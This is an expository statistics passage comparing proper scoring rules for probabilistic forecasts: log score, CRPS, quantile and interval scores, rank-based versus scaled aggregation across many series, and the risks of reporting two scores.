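A single outlier can decide the ranking under both the log score and the CRPS. Bolin and Wallin compare two models on two outcomes, 0 and 0.5. For the first outcome, both forecasts have mean 0, but the first model's standard deviation is 0.01 and the second's is 0.1. Both models miss the second outcome badly: the first model's forecast has mean 5 and standard deviation 0.8, and the second's has mean 4.9 and standard deviation 0.85. The second model has the better average log score (−6.38 against −6.42) and the better average CRPS (1.97 against 2.02), although the first model's forecast was far sharper for the outcome that both predicted well.

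Bolin and Wallin (2023) cap the distances $|X-y|$ and $|X-X'|$ inside the CRPS at a constant. The resulting score is still proper, whereas a clipped log score is not. But the cap is a fixed number in the units of the data, so it offers little protection against an error that is large only relative to a small spread. In the published version, they say that anyone specifically interested in extremes does not need a robust score.

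### Many series at once

An analyst with thousands of series has to combine their scores. One way is to divide each series' average score by a measure of its scale and average the results. Another is to rank the models on each series and average the ranks, which avoids scaling. In *Model selection with proper scoring rules on data sets of time series* (June 2026), Corani, Damato and colleagues asked which method to trust when the two disagree.

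They began with a simulation in which the true distribution was a standard Gaussian and a rival model had a standard deviation of 0.85. They scored both on 100,000 test sets of 4, 28 or 100 observations, using the CRPS and the quantile score, which for a stated quantile $q$ at level $p$ is

$$\mathrm{QS}_p = \begin{cases} 2(1-p)(q-y) & \text{if } y<q,\\ 2p\,(y-q) & \text{if } y\ge q.\end{cases}$$

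The true model had the best mean score every time. For the 0.99 quantile, the wrong model had the best mean rank with 4 and 28 observations, and the true model did only with 100. Most short test sets contain no outcome above the 0.99 quantile, and on those the model whose quantile is too low has a lower loss. Ranks count how often a model wins and ignore how large its loss is on the few sets with an extreme outcome. Medians and win rates fail in the same way.

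Corani and colleagues then compared Poisson and negative binomial forecasts of intermittent demand on three data sets, the largest with 30,490 daily series from the M5 forecasting competition. For the 0.995 quantile there, the Poisson had the better mean rank at every test length up to the full 28 days, but the negative binomial had the better mean scaled score at every length, with each of three scaling factors. They assume, reasonably, that the negative binomial is the right answer because it allows for spikes in demand and the literature supports it. They recommend using the mean scaled score and checking the conclusion with at least two scaling factors.

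The study did not test the log score, which needs no scaling factor because differences in log score between forecasts do not depend on the units. Dividing log scores by a scale would make the results depend on the units.

Choosing the model with the best mean rank can also give the wrong answer when the ranks are based on log scores and the test sets are very short. In the same simulation, the true model leads by 0.030 nat per observation on average, yet the rival has the higher log score on 64% of test sets with one observation, 50.4% with four and 30% with 28. Averaging the log scores themselves avoids this problem.

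### Choosing by purpose

Dawid and Musio (2014), in *Bayesian Model Selection Based on Proper Scoring Rules*, observe that a score can be based on the loss in a real decision or chosen for convenience. They add that moving away from the log score typically sacrifices some statistical efficiency for robustness or easier computation.

| What the user has or needs | Score |
|---|---|
| A full distribution for uses not yet known | Mean log score |
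| Errors that cost in proportion to their size | CRPS |
| One quantile | Quantile score at that level |
| One tail | Censored likelihood score |
| Point forecasts of the mean | Squared error |
| Point forecasts of the median | Absolute error |
| Point forecasts and distributions together | CRPS |
| Simulated values only | CRPS or SCRPS |
| A set of quantiles only | Weighted interval score |

The log score is a good choice when a forecast's use is unknown, because a user may care about any part of the distribution and the log score penalises badly wrong probabilities anywhere in it. If the use is known, a score that matches it is better. Bosse and colleagues suggest the log score for hospital bed capacity, where planners may prefer too much caution to too much confidence. But if a missing bed costs nine times as much as an empty one, the number of beds with the lowest expected cost is the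 0.9 quantile of demand, and the quantile score at 0.9 is proportional to the cost of having too many or too few beds.

For simulated values $x_1,\dots,x_K$, the CRPS needs no density estimate:

$$\frac1K\sum_i|x_i-y| - \frac{1}{2K^2}\sum_i\sum_j|x_i-x_j|.$$

When $K$ is small, $K(K-1)$ should replace $K^2$ to remove a bias.

For forecasts given as quantiles, choosing between the weighted interval score and the CRPS usually makes little difference. *Quantile Forecast Matching with a Bayesian Quantile Gaussian Process Model* (2025) fitted full distributions to the quantiles that 39 teams submitted for the 2023–24 US flu season. Sixteen teams had the same rank under both scores, and more than half moved by three places or fewer.

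Some economists choose the CRPS even when they have a predictive density. The usual reasons, given in *Origins and Nature of Macroeconomic Instability in Vector Autoregressions* (2025), are that it gives credit for probability placed near the outcome and is less sensitive to outliers. These are good reasons when the forecasts will guide ordinary decisions, but not when the goal is to find which model best describes the data, including crises.

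### Reporting two scores

Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen recommend always using a combination of scores. They drew outcomes from a Gaussian and compared the true distribution with four fitted ones: Gaussian, Student t, log-normal and Gumbel (a skewed distribution). With a million forecasts, every score ranked the two Gaussians first and the Gumbel last. With 1,000, the CRPS ranked the log-normal above the fitted Gaussian, and only the log score gave the expected order. When the true distribution was a Gumbel, the CRPS from 1,000 forecasts ranked it third. These results favour the log score for judging shape, though the differences were often not significant even with a million forecasts.

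The objection to using two scores is that a researcher has two chances to get a favorable result. If two models are equally good, each does better on a given score half the time. If the differences between the models on the two scores have a correlation of 0.8, a given model does better on at least one score 60% of the time, and a researcher who reports only that score will look successful too often.

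Naming the main score before seeing any results, and publishing the other whatever it shows, removes most of that advantage. A disagreement between the scores is then useful because it points to a particular fault. If the log score and the CRPS rank different models first, as they do for the cautious and the confident forecaster, the analyst should look at the PIT histograms. Here they would show a lopsided hump for the cautious forecaster and a U shape for the confident one.
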